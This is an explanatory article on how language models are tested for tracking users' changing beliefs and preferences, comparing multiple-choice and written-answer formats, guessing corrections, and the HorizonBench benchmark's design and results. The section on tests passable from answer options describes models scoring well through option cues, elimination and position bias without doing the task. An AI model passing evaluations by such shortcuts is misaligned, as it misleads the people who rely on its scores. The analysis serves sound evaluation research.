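# Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of belief tracking in language models

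## Belief tracking and the two ways of testing it

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Belief tracking is their ability to keep track of what a user or character currently believes or prefers, as evidence arrives over a text or conversation. People move house, change their minds and correct themselves, so some of what the model has tracked goes out of date. A belief update happens when the model replaces an earlier belief or preference with one supported by later evidence.

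In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), a belief state can be a set of facts, such as "she lives in York", or a probability distribution over possible worlds, such as 90% York and 10% Leeds. Most tests use the first, simpler form and ask for one current value.

Researchers test belief tracking in one of two ways. In the recognition format, the model selects from candidate answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. In open-ended generation, the model must write its own answer. A model can do well in one format and badly in the other, and it is often unclear which score to believe.

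### A user who moves from Leeds to York

In March a user tells her assistant that she lives in Leeds. In June, while asking for help with something else, she mentions a new job and complains that her flat in York still has no curtains. In July she asks for a restaurant recommendation for Friday evening, without ever having said that she moved.

In a multiple-choice version, the model might have to choose the best suggestion for her from restaurants in (A) Leeds, (B) York, (C) Hull and (D) Sheffield. York is correct, and the other three are wrong options, usually called distractors. Leeds is also an outdated option, meaning a distractor that was correct before the change.

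A model that picks York may have worked out that she moved. It may also have picked the last city mentioned, or guessed, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Or seeing "York" among the options may have led it back to the June message, which would otherwise have had no effect. A model that picks Leeds has probably used the March statement and failed to replace it, which makes Leeds the most informative wrong answer. But that answer doesn't show whether the model missed the June message among hundreds of others or found it and drew no conclusion. Picking Hull suggests a more basic failure, perhaps that neither statement influenced the answer.

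In an open-ended test, the model replies to her without being given any options. If it recommends somewhere in York, it has produced the city without help, and a lucky guess is much less likely, though copying the last city in the conversation would still work. If it recommends somewhere in Leeds, the tester faces the same ambiguity as before. But a written reply can be wrong, or partly wrong, in ways that a letter cannot. "A small Italian place would be nice" fits any belief about where she lives. Recommending a York restaurant that closed in 2019 combines a correct belief about the user with outdated information about York. "Are you in York full-time now?" is arguably the best reply, but a grader looking for a York restaurant may well mark it wrong.

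To answer correctly, a model may therefore need to do up to four things: keep the old statement, find the new evidence, infer that the evidence changes what was stated, and use the new value in its reply. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) try to separate some of these in *HorizonBench*, a test built on six months of simulated conversation per user. They record when each preference changed and when the user last expressed it, to distinguish between a model never seeing a preference, retrieving it wrongly and failing to update it.

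In practice, models can succeed at one step and fail at another, and the step they fail is not always the expected one. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) used a language model to write conversations in which a character's belief changes at a planned turn. In the sample dialogue, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager mentions a 24-hour rule. Six models then answered separate four-option questions about the old belief, the current belief and when the change happened. Average accuracy was 63.9% on the current belief and 67.5% on the time of the change, but only 27.7% on the old belief, where guessing would give 25%. A correct answer about the current belief is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained the old one. A model that overwrote Leeds with York would get the restaurant right but fail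 to say which city she had left.

The current-belief figure may also overstate the models' ability, since Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that phrases such as "Actually..." and "Wait..." may act as cues. These phrases marked the changes in the dialogue, whereas the woman with no curtains gave no such signal.

### Beliefs about a user and facts in the weights

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, distinguishes three places where a language model's memory can sit. Training stores some knowledge in the weights, the network's numerical parameters. The context window holds the text that the model processes at one time, including the current conversation. An external store, such as a database of notes from past chats, holds information that the system can search and copy into the context window. The user's move to York belongs in the context window or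 the external store, while general facts about York, such as its location and the names of its restaurants, are mostly in the weights, unless the assistant looks them up.

A belief that the model attributes to a user also differs from a belief of its own. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines how a model's own views, as revealed by its responses and actions, shift while it talks and reads. In belief tracking, when a user is plainly wrong about something, the model has to represent her error without adopting it.

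The distinction matters because the best evidence on writing an answer versus recognising one comes partly from facts in the weights. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and later retrained them on sentences that gave a different answer. The retrained models gave the new cure when asked to write it, but accepted both the new and the old cure when asked yes-or-no questions. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong. This looks a lot like the Leeds problem, but the mechanism differs because a conversation doesn't change the weights, and the old statement usually remains in the text, where the model can read it again.

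### How each format produces a score

There are two ways to score a multiple-choice item. The tester can ask the model for a letter and check it. This fails when the model writes a paragraph without giving a letter, and Nguyen and colleagues dropped questions whose replies did not map to one of the four options. The tester can also compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so testers often adjust for length. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct when the right response ranks above all four alternatives, and if a model selects a response directly, they treat it as the top-ranked one.

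Scoring written answers requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Exact match accepts only the reference string, so if the reference is "York", the answer "York, since her new job" fails. Word overlap gives partial credit, commonly through the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. On updates, F1 can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the reference is "She lives in York", the wrong answer "She lives in Leeds" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75, while the correct answer "York" scores 0.4.

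The usual remedy is a model grader, a second language model that decides whether the written answer is correct. Grading an answer by comparing it with a reference is called answer matching, and Davidson and colleagues graded their models' outputs this way. A grader can mark "try the place on Micklegate" as correct if it has the information that Micklegate is a street in York, but graders also make mistakes.

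### Correcting for guesses

A raw multiple-choice score mixes tracking with luck. Suppose a model truly tracks the belief on a share *p* of the questions and gets all of those right, and on the rest picks evenly among *k* options. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

Multiplying by *k* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With four options, an accuracy of 60% means *p* = (2.4 − 1)/3, or about 47%. But if two of the options are so implausible that the model can discard them without reading the conversation, as it can in some published tests, it is guessing between only two. Then *k* = 2, and the same 60% accuracy means *p* = (1.2 − 1)/1 = 20%.

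The formula lowers Nguyen and colleagues' average on current beliefs from 63.9% to about 52%, and their average on old beliefs from 27.7% to less than 4%. It can also show that guessing doesn't explain all of a format gap, the difference between a model's scores on the same questions in the two formats. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It wrote the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. With *k* = 2 that becomes 68%, so guessing explains roughly half of the 34-point gap.

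The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it has not tracked a belief, which is not always true. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1-8B, scored 12.1% on old beliefs, for which the formula gives an impossible *p* = −17%. The model favoured a particular wrong answer, most likely the new belief, which is among the options in the sample question. Outdated options can likewise draw a model away from the new belief. A model that tracks half the changes and picks Leeds on the rest scores 50%, but the formula gives 33%, which is too low. For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so accuracy on the remaining questions can fall below the 20% expected from even guessing among five options.

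### The same questions in both formats

In a paired design, the tester asks the same model the same questions in both formats and compares the results question by question. The model may answer a given question correctly in both formats, only in multiple-choice, only in open-ended, or in neither.

| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selected option right | The model picks York and also writes York. Tracking is the likeliest explanation. | A recognition-only item. The options helped, the model guessed, or it failed to put the new value into a reply. |
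| Selected option wrong | A generation-only item. A distractor misled the model, or the grader was too generous. | No sign of tracking. The error itself (Leeds or Hull) may show which step failed. |

The format gap is the number of recognition-only items minus the number of generation-only items, divided by the total, so very different tables can produce the same gap. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It tracks 40 of the beliefs, writes those 40 answers correctly, and guesses the other 60 when given options. If it guesses 15 of them right, it scores 55% on multiple choice and 40% on open-ended questions, and all 15 recognition-only items are lucky guesses. Another model could get the same two scores with 20 items right in both formats, 35 recognition-only and 20 generation-only. The options often helped this second model and often hurt it, but the gap alone doesn't show that.

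Repeating the multiple-choice questions with the options reordered helps distinguish the two. Of the 15 items the first model guessed correctly, it will get only about four right again if its guesses are independent.

### Recognition and recall in people

Psychologists have compared the two formats for decades, calling them recognition and recall. People usually do better at recognition. The Noba textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* gives the standard reason, which is that a recognition test shows people the thing they are trying to remember, and it is hard to imagine a better cue.

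The answer itself is not always the better cue, though. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 students learn 48 word pairs such as "tooth-ache" and "air-port" until they could twice in a row produce the second word of every pair when given the first. He then gave them a sheet of 96 words and unlimited time to tick the second words they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48, though they had just recalled all of them without error. Apparently "port" on its own was a weaker cue than "air".

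Tulving and Donald Thomson built this into a general account in 1973. In a typical experiment, people study a pair such as "glue-chair", fail to recognise "chair" as a word they studied, and then produce it when they see "glue". Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, states the underlying principle, called encoding specificity, that a cue works to the extent that it matches the form in which memory stored the information.

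Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found that people failed to recognise as famous 53.4% of the surnames that they later recalled from a cue. The failure rate depends heavily on how ambiguous the surname is. *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984) reported a rate of about 35% for common surnames such as Cooper and 1.4% for unique ones such as Kierkegaard.

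Producing the right word doesn't prove that someone remembers it either. In *Recallable but not recognizable*, Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether each word was studied or new immediately after producing it. People judged as new 22% of the studied words they produced with a strongly related cue, compared with 7% without cues. Brain recordings suggest that in these cases the cue may have supplied the word by association. A model does something similar when it writes "York" because York was the last city in the text.

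The human results apply only partly to language models. Tulving explained that recall can beat recognition only when the two tests offer different cues, and his students had "air" in one test but not the other. In a paired design for a language model, the multiple-choice prompt normally contains everything in the open prompt, plus the options. Missing cues therefore can't explain many generation-only items, and misleading cues are a more likely explanation. Misleading cues affect people too. In one experiment that Noba describes, people who had heard a list of words related to "window" recognised 72% of the words they had heard, and 84% of the time claimed to have heard "window", which was never on the list. Leeds is a stronger lure than "window" because the user did say it.

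## HorizonBench: choosing a reply that fits a changed preference

Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test whether models choose replies that fit a user's outdated preferences. In each of its 4,245 questions, the model is given six months of simulated conversation and must choose which of five candidate replies to the user's latest message suits her best. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

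A model that picks that reply seems to have remembered what she said but not updated when her preference changed. Li and colleagues call this belief-update failure and report it in all 25 models in their main experiment. The best evidence for it comes from a later, much smaller experiment.

### From a life event to five replies

Real chat logs don't record what a user prefers at a given moment or when that preference changed. Li and colleagues therefore use a generator that first sets what a simulated user prefers and when those preferences change. A language model then writes conversations to match.

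In HorizonBench, each user has a profile and a set of preferences. Related preferences are linked, so a change in diet can alter a user's choice of restaurant and then her plans for evenings out. Most life events change no preferences, but each has a 15% chance of changing a linked group of two to five. A language model generates the event and the new preferences together, and the user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a Socratic reply is wrong even though it matches the only preference she has stated.

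The 15% is based on a study of real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated their preferences seven times, including six preferences that they thought a planned event might affect. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of those six had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A cut-off of two points raises the rate to 45.7%, and a cut-off of four lowers it to 6.6%. The study is evidence that preferences shift around life events, but not that an onlooker could guess the new preference from the event.

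Once a preference hasn't come up for 30 days, the generator can write a conversation in which the assistant's reply has to reflect it. That reply becomes the correct option. To create the wrong options, a language model proposes four contrasting values for the same attribute. If the preference has changed, its earlier value replaces one of the four. The model then rewrites the reply to fit each value. In some histories, the user also shows the new preference in a later conversation, so the life event isn't always the only clue to the change.

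OpenAI's o3 (981 questions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1,052) and Gemini 3 Flash (2,212) each generated a set of users and questions. The history for each question averages about 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

The last step filters the questions, keeping only those that five models all get wrong when they see the options and the test conversation but not the full history. Of 45,006 candidates, 9.4% survived. If the models had guessed evenly and independently, about a third would have survived (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At least one model could therefore usually find the right reply without the history, and the surviving questions are the exceptions.

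### The restaurant owner

In the worked example, a restaurant owner shows in an early conversation that she likes advice in the form of stories. Life events over the following months shift her preference to step-by-step action plans. When she asks for help again, reply A tells a story and reply B gives a three-step plan. Both make sense as answers to her message, and B is better only because of the history.

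A model that picks A may have remembered her taste for stories and missed the change, or it may not have used the history at all and found A the better reply. The choice alone doesn't show which. Picking B is somewhat stronger evidence that a model used the history, since none of five models without it picked B.

The example also differs from the move to York in the previous section, which determined which city someone lives in. Nothing that happens to a restaurant owner determines how she likes her advice, and another owner might go through the same events and still enjoy a good story. In the simulated world, 85% of life events change no preferences, so a reader who kept to the last stated preference after hearing of an event would usually be right. However, the generator writes the events that do change preferences specifically to bear on those preferences, which should make them more informative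 than most.

### How the models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). When the models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, against the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. Every model chose it more than 25% of the time, 23 of them significantly more.

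HorizonBench scores don't simply rise with general ability. Li and colleagues later tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions, all about changed preferences. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score is strange because Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 31.8% on changed preferences in the main experiment. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o scored 24.6% overall and GPT-5 scored 13.5%.

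The two signs of belief-update failure are also small. Out of 100 questions about changed preferences, the average model gets about 75 wrong and chooses the outdated reply on about 22 of those. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies, it would choose the outdated one about 19 times, or about three fewer.

Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on 45% of questions about unchanged preferences and 49% of questions about changed ones. A model that remembered every stated preference but never updated any would score close to 100% on unchanged preferences and close to zero on changed ones, and none of the tested models came close to that pattern. Since unchanged preferences require no updating, something else must cause the errors on them, and it probably causes most of the errors on changed preferences too.

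### The outdated option on three sets of questions

The results look different when split by the model that wrote the questions.

| Written by | Questions | Candidates that survived the filter | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences | Outdated replies among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 5.1% | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 8.0% | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
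| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 17.4% | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

The accuracy gap is nearly the same in all three sets, so changed preferences seem to be slightly harder. But the excess choices of the outdated reply come almost entirely from the questions o3 wrote. On the second and third sets, which hold 77% of the questions, models chose that reply about as often as an even spread would predict. If models had a general tendency to favor old preferences, it ought to appear regardless of who wrote the questions.

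One possible explanation is that o3 wrote more tempting outdated replies or less tempting alternatives. The generator's instructions call for invented values that contrast as much as possible, but the user did hold the earlier value, and it fits the rest of her profile. A model with only a rough sense of her might therefore choose the earlier value over the invented ones without recalling what she said. This could happen in all three sets, so the explanation works only if o3 wrote its options differently from the other two models.

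In the earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, Li and colleagues reported that models chose the outdated value in over a third of their wrong answers, about 1.5 times the rate expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. This holds for o3's questions but not for the whole benchmark.

HorizonBench also used o3's 981 questions to test the effect of how clearly users express their preferences. In one rewrite of the conversations, users stated their preferences plainly, and in the other they only hinted at them in passing. Outdated preferences made up 49.7% of wrong answers with plain statements and 58.8% with hints, and the paper concludes that models short of cues fall back on the value that appeared earlier and more often. But the original conversations, which should fall between the two rewrites in clarity, gave 38.2%, the lowest of the three.

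The HorizonBench paper's own later counts don't fit the idea well either. In all three sets, the history mentions the new value more often than the old one for about two-thirds of the questions about changed preferences. On o3's questions, average accuracy was 34.4% when the old value came up more often and 20.8% when the new one did. The pattern was similar on Claude's questions (29.2% and 21.5%) and slightly reversed on Gemini's (22.3% and 25.5%). If models were tracking the current preference, or following the most frequent one, extra mentions of the new value should have helped.

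A test with shorter histories supports the belief-update interpretation more strongly. When the user had expressed the preference no more than 14 days before the question, the accuracy gap widened to 5.7 points and the outdated share was 47.7%, and both signs appeared in all 25 models. Forgetting over months can't explain these results. Still, the histories ran to about 95,000 tokens, and only 233 of the 1,778 questions involved a change.

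### Why scores fall below 20%

In April, Li and colleagues attributed the ten scores below 20% to the outdated replies, which they thought drew the models away from the right answer. That explanation is hard to defend because their table shows that eight of the 25 models also scored below 20% on unchanged preferences, where no option is outdated. These included GPT-5 at 15.4% and GPT-5-mini at 13.3%. In November, they attributed the low scores to the filter instead.

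The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that on each surviving question the filter models share one favourite reply, which must be wrong or the question would not have survived. A model that makes no use of the history picks the same favourite on a share *s* of questions, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other four replies, one of which is correct. Its accuracy is then

*f* = (1 − *s*)/4

If *s* is 0.2, as it would be by chance, *f* is 20%. If *s* is 0.5, *f* is 12.5%, the same as GPT-5-mini's overall score. A model can therefore score that low without any belief about the user, even an outdated one. The five filter models may have had different favourites, which would make the formula more complicated but wouldn't change this conclusion.

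The same thing happens outside personalisation. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered a bank of four-option exam questions for Ukrainian judges by removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer with the question hidden. Haiku scored 20.4% without the question on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected by chance, because the filter had kept questions on which the option Haiku tended to pick was wrong. Ovcharov argues that models with similar preferences inherit the error. The inherited effect was mild, and most other models scored close to what would be expected from their bias toward certain answer positions alone. The effect may be stronger in HorizonBench, which requires five models to fail.

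Ovcharov also found that GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the remaining questions with the question hidden, so a filter built on some models doesn't protect a test against a stronger one. The HorizonBench filter shows only that five models failed without the full history. Gemini 4 Argon might not fail, and some of its 63.5% could come from the options and the final conversation alone. The next section discusses this kind of shortcut.

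The correction for guessing therefore needs each model's own floor in place of one in five. If *a* is accuracy and *f* is what the model would score without the history, the share of beliefs it tracks is

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

Lowering the floor from 20% to 12.5% raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 41% to 46%. For the average model, the same change doubles the estimate, from about 8% to 16%.

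The 25% reference for outdated replies has a similar weakness, because the filter selects questions with an attractive wrong reply. If that reply is usually the outdated one, models will pick it more than a quarter of the time even if they remember nothing. If it is usually a different one, models will pick the outdated reply less often, which will hide some failures to update. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter so that only three of the five models had to fail a question, the outdated share of wrong answers was 54.3%, compared with 38.2% on o3's strictly filtered questions. Average accuracy was also higher, at 38.9% compared with 27.0%. The strict filter may therefore make belief-update failure look rarer than it is. A better reference than 25% would be how often the same model picks the outdated reply when it can't see the history.

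### Whether the right reply can be worked out

None of this matters much unless the questions are fair. A question is fair if a careful reader could infer the new value from the life event and recognise that value in the correct reply.

In April, Li and colleagues relied on people who reviewed the user's history and then chose among the five replies. The majority answer from three annotators was correct on 63.7% of questions in one round and 56.4% in another. These rounds used earlier versions of the generator and exposed some bad questions, such as ones with options that paraphrased each other. By November, they had concluded that asking people to absorb a book's worth of chat for each question does not give a meaningful benchmark, and they tested the two conditions separately.

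For the first, they took 60 questions about changed preferences. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the preference being tested, its earlier value and what the user said in the conversation about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority picked the intended value on 86.7% of questions, and on 83.3% of the 36 where the event was the only evidence. So the changes can mostly be inferred, which answers part of the worry about the restaurant owner. But the annotators had a far easier job than the models, because they didn't have to find the event or work out which preference it affected. They also knew from the task's wording that something had just happened to the user that might matter.

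For the second condition, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read the replies to 1,000 questions one at a time, without the history or the other options. Given the attribute's name and its five possible values, each model picked the value that the reply expressed. GPT-6 Astra picked the intended value for 81.6% of replies, and Gemini 4 Argon for 82.0%.

That is decent, but the models still read nearly one reply in five as expressing something else. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the user would probably lose marks on questions with such replies, although seeing the replies side by side might help. If misreadings were independent, the models would read all five replies as intended on only about 37% of questions. Misreadings probably cluster in the harder questions, so the true share should be higher. Multiplying the annotators' 86.7% by 82% gives a rough ceiling of about 71% for a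 model that infers changes as well as the annotators did. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% isn't far below that.

However, unclear changes don't explain the other models' low scores. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended value, the original 25 models averaged 29.9% with the full history, compared with 25.1% on changed preferences generally. GPT-6 Astra got 33.3% of the 42 right, and Gemini 4 Argon got 76.2%.

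### One sentence that states the change

The strongest evidence for belief-update failure comes from what Li and colleagues call the matched-evidence test, which uses the 200-question sample. For each question, they kept only the conversations that expressed the old value, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later expressed the new value. This shortened the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another condition, they added one sentence to the life-event conversation, in which the user says her preference has changed and names the new value.

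In another test, each model first read the past conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes on the user. It was told to record any change and the reason for it. It then answered from its notes and the test conversation. The table gives correct answers and outdated replies as shares of all answers, while the shares above are of wrong answers only.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
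|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

Removing more than 95% of the text didn't help either model, so finding the evidence in a long history is not the main obstacle. Stating the change explicitly raised scores by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the outdated reply on 76 questions when the change was only implied, and it got 33 of them right once the user stated the change. Gemini 4 Argon had chosen the outdated reply on 47 questions and got 27 of them right.

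The result also holds despite the problem with o3's questions. On the Gemini 3 Flash set, where the original 25 models showed no excess of outdated replies, stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 24 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 16. With the full history, outdated replies made up about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, well above the older models' 29.2%.

The extra sentence might have helped only by giving the models a word to match against the options. To check, Li and colleagues paraphrased it without any of the value's content words, and in another control replaced it with a remark about clearing out an email inbox after the event. For GPT-6 Astra, the paraphrase added 16.9 points and the inbox remark added nothing, which strongly suggests that the sentence's meaning produced the gain. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the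 inbox remark 4.6, with wide margins of error on both, so much of its gain might come from any second mention of the life event.

The added sentence indicates both that something changed and which preference matters for the coming question. All 200 questions involve a change, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two pieces of information. Another control, restating an unchanged preference in the same place, would separate them. If that also raised scores by 20 points, the added sentence would mainly be helping by identifying the relevant preference. This is plausible because models do almost as badly on unchanged preferences as on changed ones.

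Stating the change removed about 30% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 26% of Gemini 4 Argon's. Taken at face value, this means that failing to infer the change accounts for a substantial minority of their errors. The remaining errors are harder to explain, because GPT-6 Astra could name the value behind a single reply about 82% of the time but still got half the questions wrong when told the new value. Perhaps it often picked the reply it would favour for any user. If it favours the same replies as the filter models, the filter makes that choice almost certainly wrong.

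When Li and colleagues gave models only the passages that a search picked out by keyword, similarity of meaning or recency, instead of the full history, accuracy fell for every model. Using Mem0, a commercial memory product, did no better than giving models the full history. A search for what someone likes tends to find the old statement, because the conversation about the life event never names the new preference.

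### Choosing a reply and writing one

In April, Li and colleagues listed the multiple-choice format as a limitation, acknowledging that it tests preference tracking by recognition. They left open-ended generation for later. In the November version, they dropped that limitation and presented the task as ranking replies by how well each suits the user. Researchers use the same method to test reward models, which score candidate outputs during chatbot training.

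The new description of the task as ranking is fair for a reward model, which compares replies that already exist. But HorizonBench's stated motivation is assistants that talk with the same person for months, and those assistants have to write their replies. Calling the task ranking adds no evidence about what a model would write, because the model still only chooses one of five replies.

Li and colleagues have a good argument for using multiple-choice options. They want to know whether a wrong answer relies on the old preference, and a written reply may not reveal that. A message to the restaurant owner could open with an anecdote and end with three steps, and two graders might disagree about which preference it served. When five replies are supposed to differ in a single attribute, each choice corresponds to one recorded value and nobody has to interpret it. The 82% result weakens this argument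 somewhat, because interpretation still happens earlier, when a model writes the options.

A test of changed preferences doesn't have to offer answer options. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has assistants write their own replies, and relying on an expired or changed preference counts as an outright failure. In one task, which closely resembles the Leeds and York example, the user moves to another city without saying so and then asks for a local recommendation. The eight systems tested scored between 46.7% and 70.0% on this task, and between 56.9% and 79.7% on questions about changed preferences. STALE, which a later section covers, also checks written answers for outdated beliefs. A city is easier to spot in a reply than a taste for stories, so this approach probably suits some preferences better than others.

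A written reply could also show behavior that a multiple-choice answer can't. The assistant might check with the new chief executive, as it might with the woman in York, before assuming that anything has changed. It might update only partly, giving her a direct framework but still addressing her as someone who enjoys debate. Or it might ignore her preferences and write in its usual style. This last possibility is a problem for open-ended tests, because a chatbot that writes step-by-step plans for everyone would appear to have tracked the restaurant owner's preferences perfectly. A tester would need to compare each reply with one the model writes without any history.

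The note-taking test is the part of HorizonBench closest to open-ended generation, since the models had to write down what they believed about the user before seeing any options. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 58.0% to 42.0%, and its share of outdated replies rose from 23.5% to 31.5%. It may have failed to notice some changes until the question and the options pointed to them. But it also had to summarize the user within 400 words without knowing which preference would matter, so some of the drop may come from details it left out to fit the limit.

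A paired design would be more informative. The same models could answer the same 200 questions without seeing the candidate replies, and a model grader could sort their answers by the five recorded values. Judging by the option check, the grader would misplace nearly one answer in five, an error rate that is tolerable for measuring an effect of 22 points but much too high for an effect of 3 points.

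## Tests that can be passed from the answer options

Researchers have compared multiple-choice and written answers in many experiments, mostly on general knowledge and mathematics. Models tend to score much higher when they can see the options, and they often pick the right option even when the question is hidden. A model could likewise use the options to score well on a multiple-choice test of beliefs while tracking those beliefs little or not at all.

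### How options help a model that lacks the answer

The wording of the options sometimes reveals the correct answer. WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, a piece on writing better exam questions, describes one question whose correct answer is longer and sounds more professional than the others, and another that ends in "an" when only one option begins with a vowel. Belief questions can have the same flaw. Suppose a vegetarian tells her assistant that she has started eating meat again, and the tester later asks whether she now describes herself as an (A) vegetarian, (B) omnivore, (C) pescatarian or (D) vegan. The assistant can pick B from the grammar alone, because only "omnivore" fits after "an".

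A model can also eliminate options. If the question about the woman from Leeds is "Where does she live now?", the word "now" suggests that she has moved. A model that remembers only the March statement can therefore rule out Leeds and guess among York, Hull and Sheffield. It will pick York a third of the time without using the June message. If a test covers only changed beliefs, ruling out the old answer improves the model's odds of guessing correctly on every question.

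Working backwards from the options is harder to detect. To answer an open question about where a woman in the conversation lives, the model has to connect a complaint about curtains with her address. Given four cities as options, it can search the conversation for each one, find Leeds mentioned in March, York in June, and Hull and Sheffield not at all, and choose York because it came later. The model does read the conversation, but it gets the words to search for from the options.

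Some models also favour a position in the list. Suppose a model that can't tell where she lives picks B 40% of the time and each of the other three letters 20%. If the correct answer appears equally often in every position, the preference cancels out and the model scores 25%. If B is correct on half the questions, it scores 30%. Shuffling the options removes this advantage but not the preference, which can still lead the model to a wrong answer when York is D, even if it tracked the belief.

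### Answering with the question hidden

In a choices-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from the choices alone, then tested it on held-out questions. The last column below applies the first section's correction for guessing to estimate the share of questions that can be answered from the options alone, assuming the model guesses evenly on the rest.

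| Benchmark | Content | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | How a short text continues | 4 | 93% | 91% |

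The corrected share nearly doubled on MMLU-Pro, even though its extra wrong options should have made guessing harder. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote those options in a different style from the originals. The problem remains when a language model writes all the questions and options. The trained model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU made this way. Language models also write many belief tests, so those tests may have the same problem.

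GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Models that are only prompted with the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better (93% against 87%). HorizonBench's filter also relied on prompting, so it may have left cues that a trained model would find.

These scores show that the options contain usable information, but not that models normally use it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when given only MMLU-Pro's answer options. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can see the question may not use the shortcut.

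In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied how models answer from the options alone without being trained to do so. They gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. GPT-5.6 later got more than half of Ovcharov's filtered exam questions right with the question hidden, which suggests that the ability has grown.

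The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model inferred a question on ARC, it matched the real one 83% of the time if the model then chose correctly and 9% of the time if it chose wrongly.

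Balepur and colleagues argue from this that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. A model that rejects "spiders eat grass" is using the knowledge that a science test is supposed to measure. This defence is reasonable for a science test but fails for belief tracking, because general knowledge doesn't reveal where a particular woman lives. A model that picks York without seeing the conversation has not tracked her beliefs, even if it reasoned well.

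### Which score predicts a written answer

Chandak and colleagues also checked which automatic scores agree with the correctness of what a model actually writes. They began with MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can verify, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest ones. To measure agreement they used Scott's π,

π = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of answers on which two graders agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

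| Scoring method | Agreement with verified written answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Compare the likelihood of each option as a completion | 0.07 |
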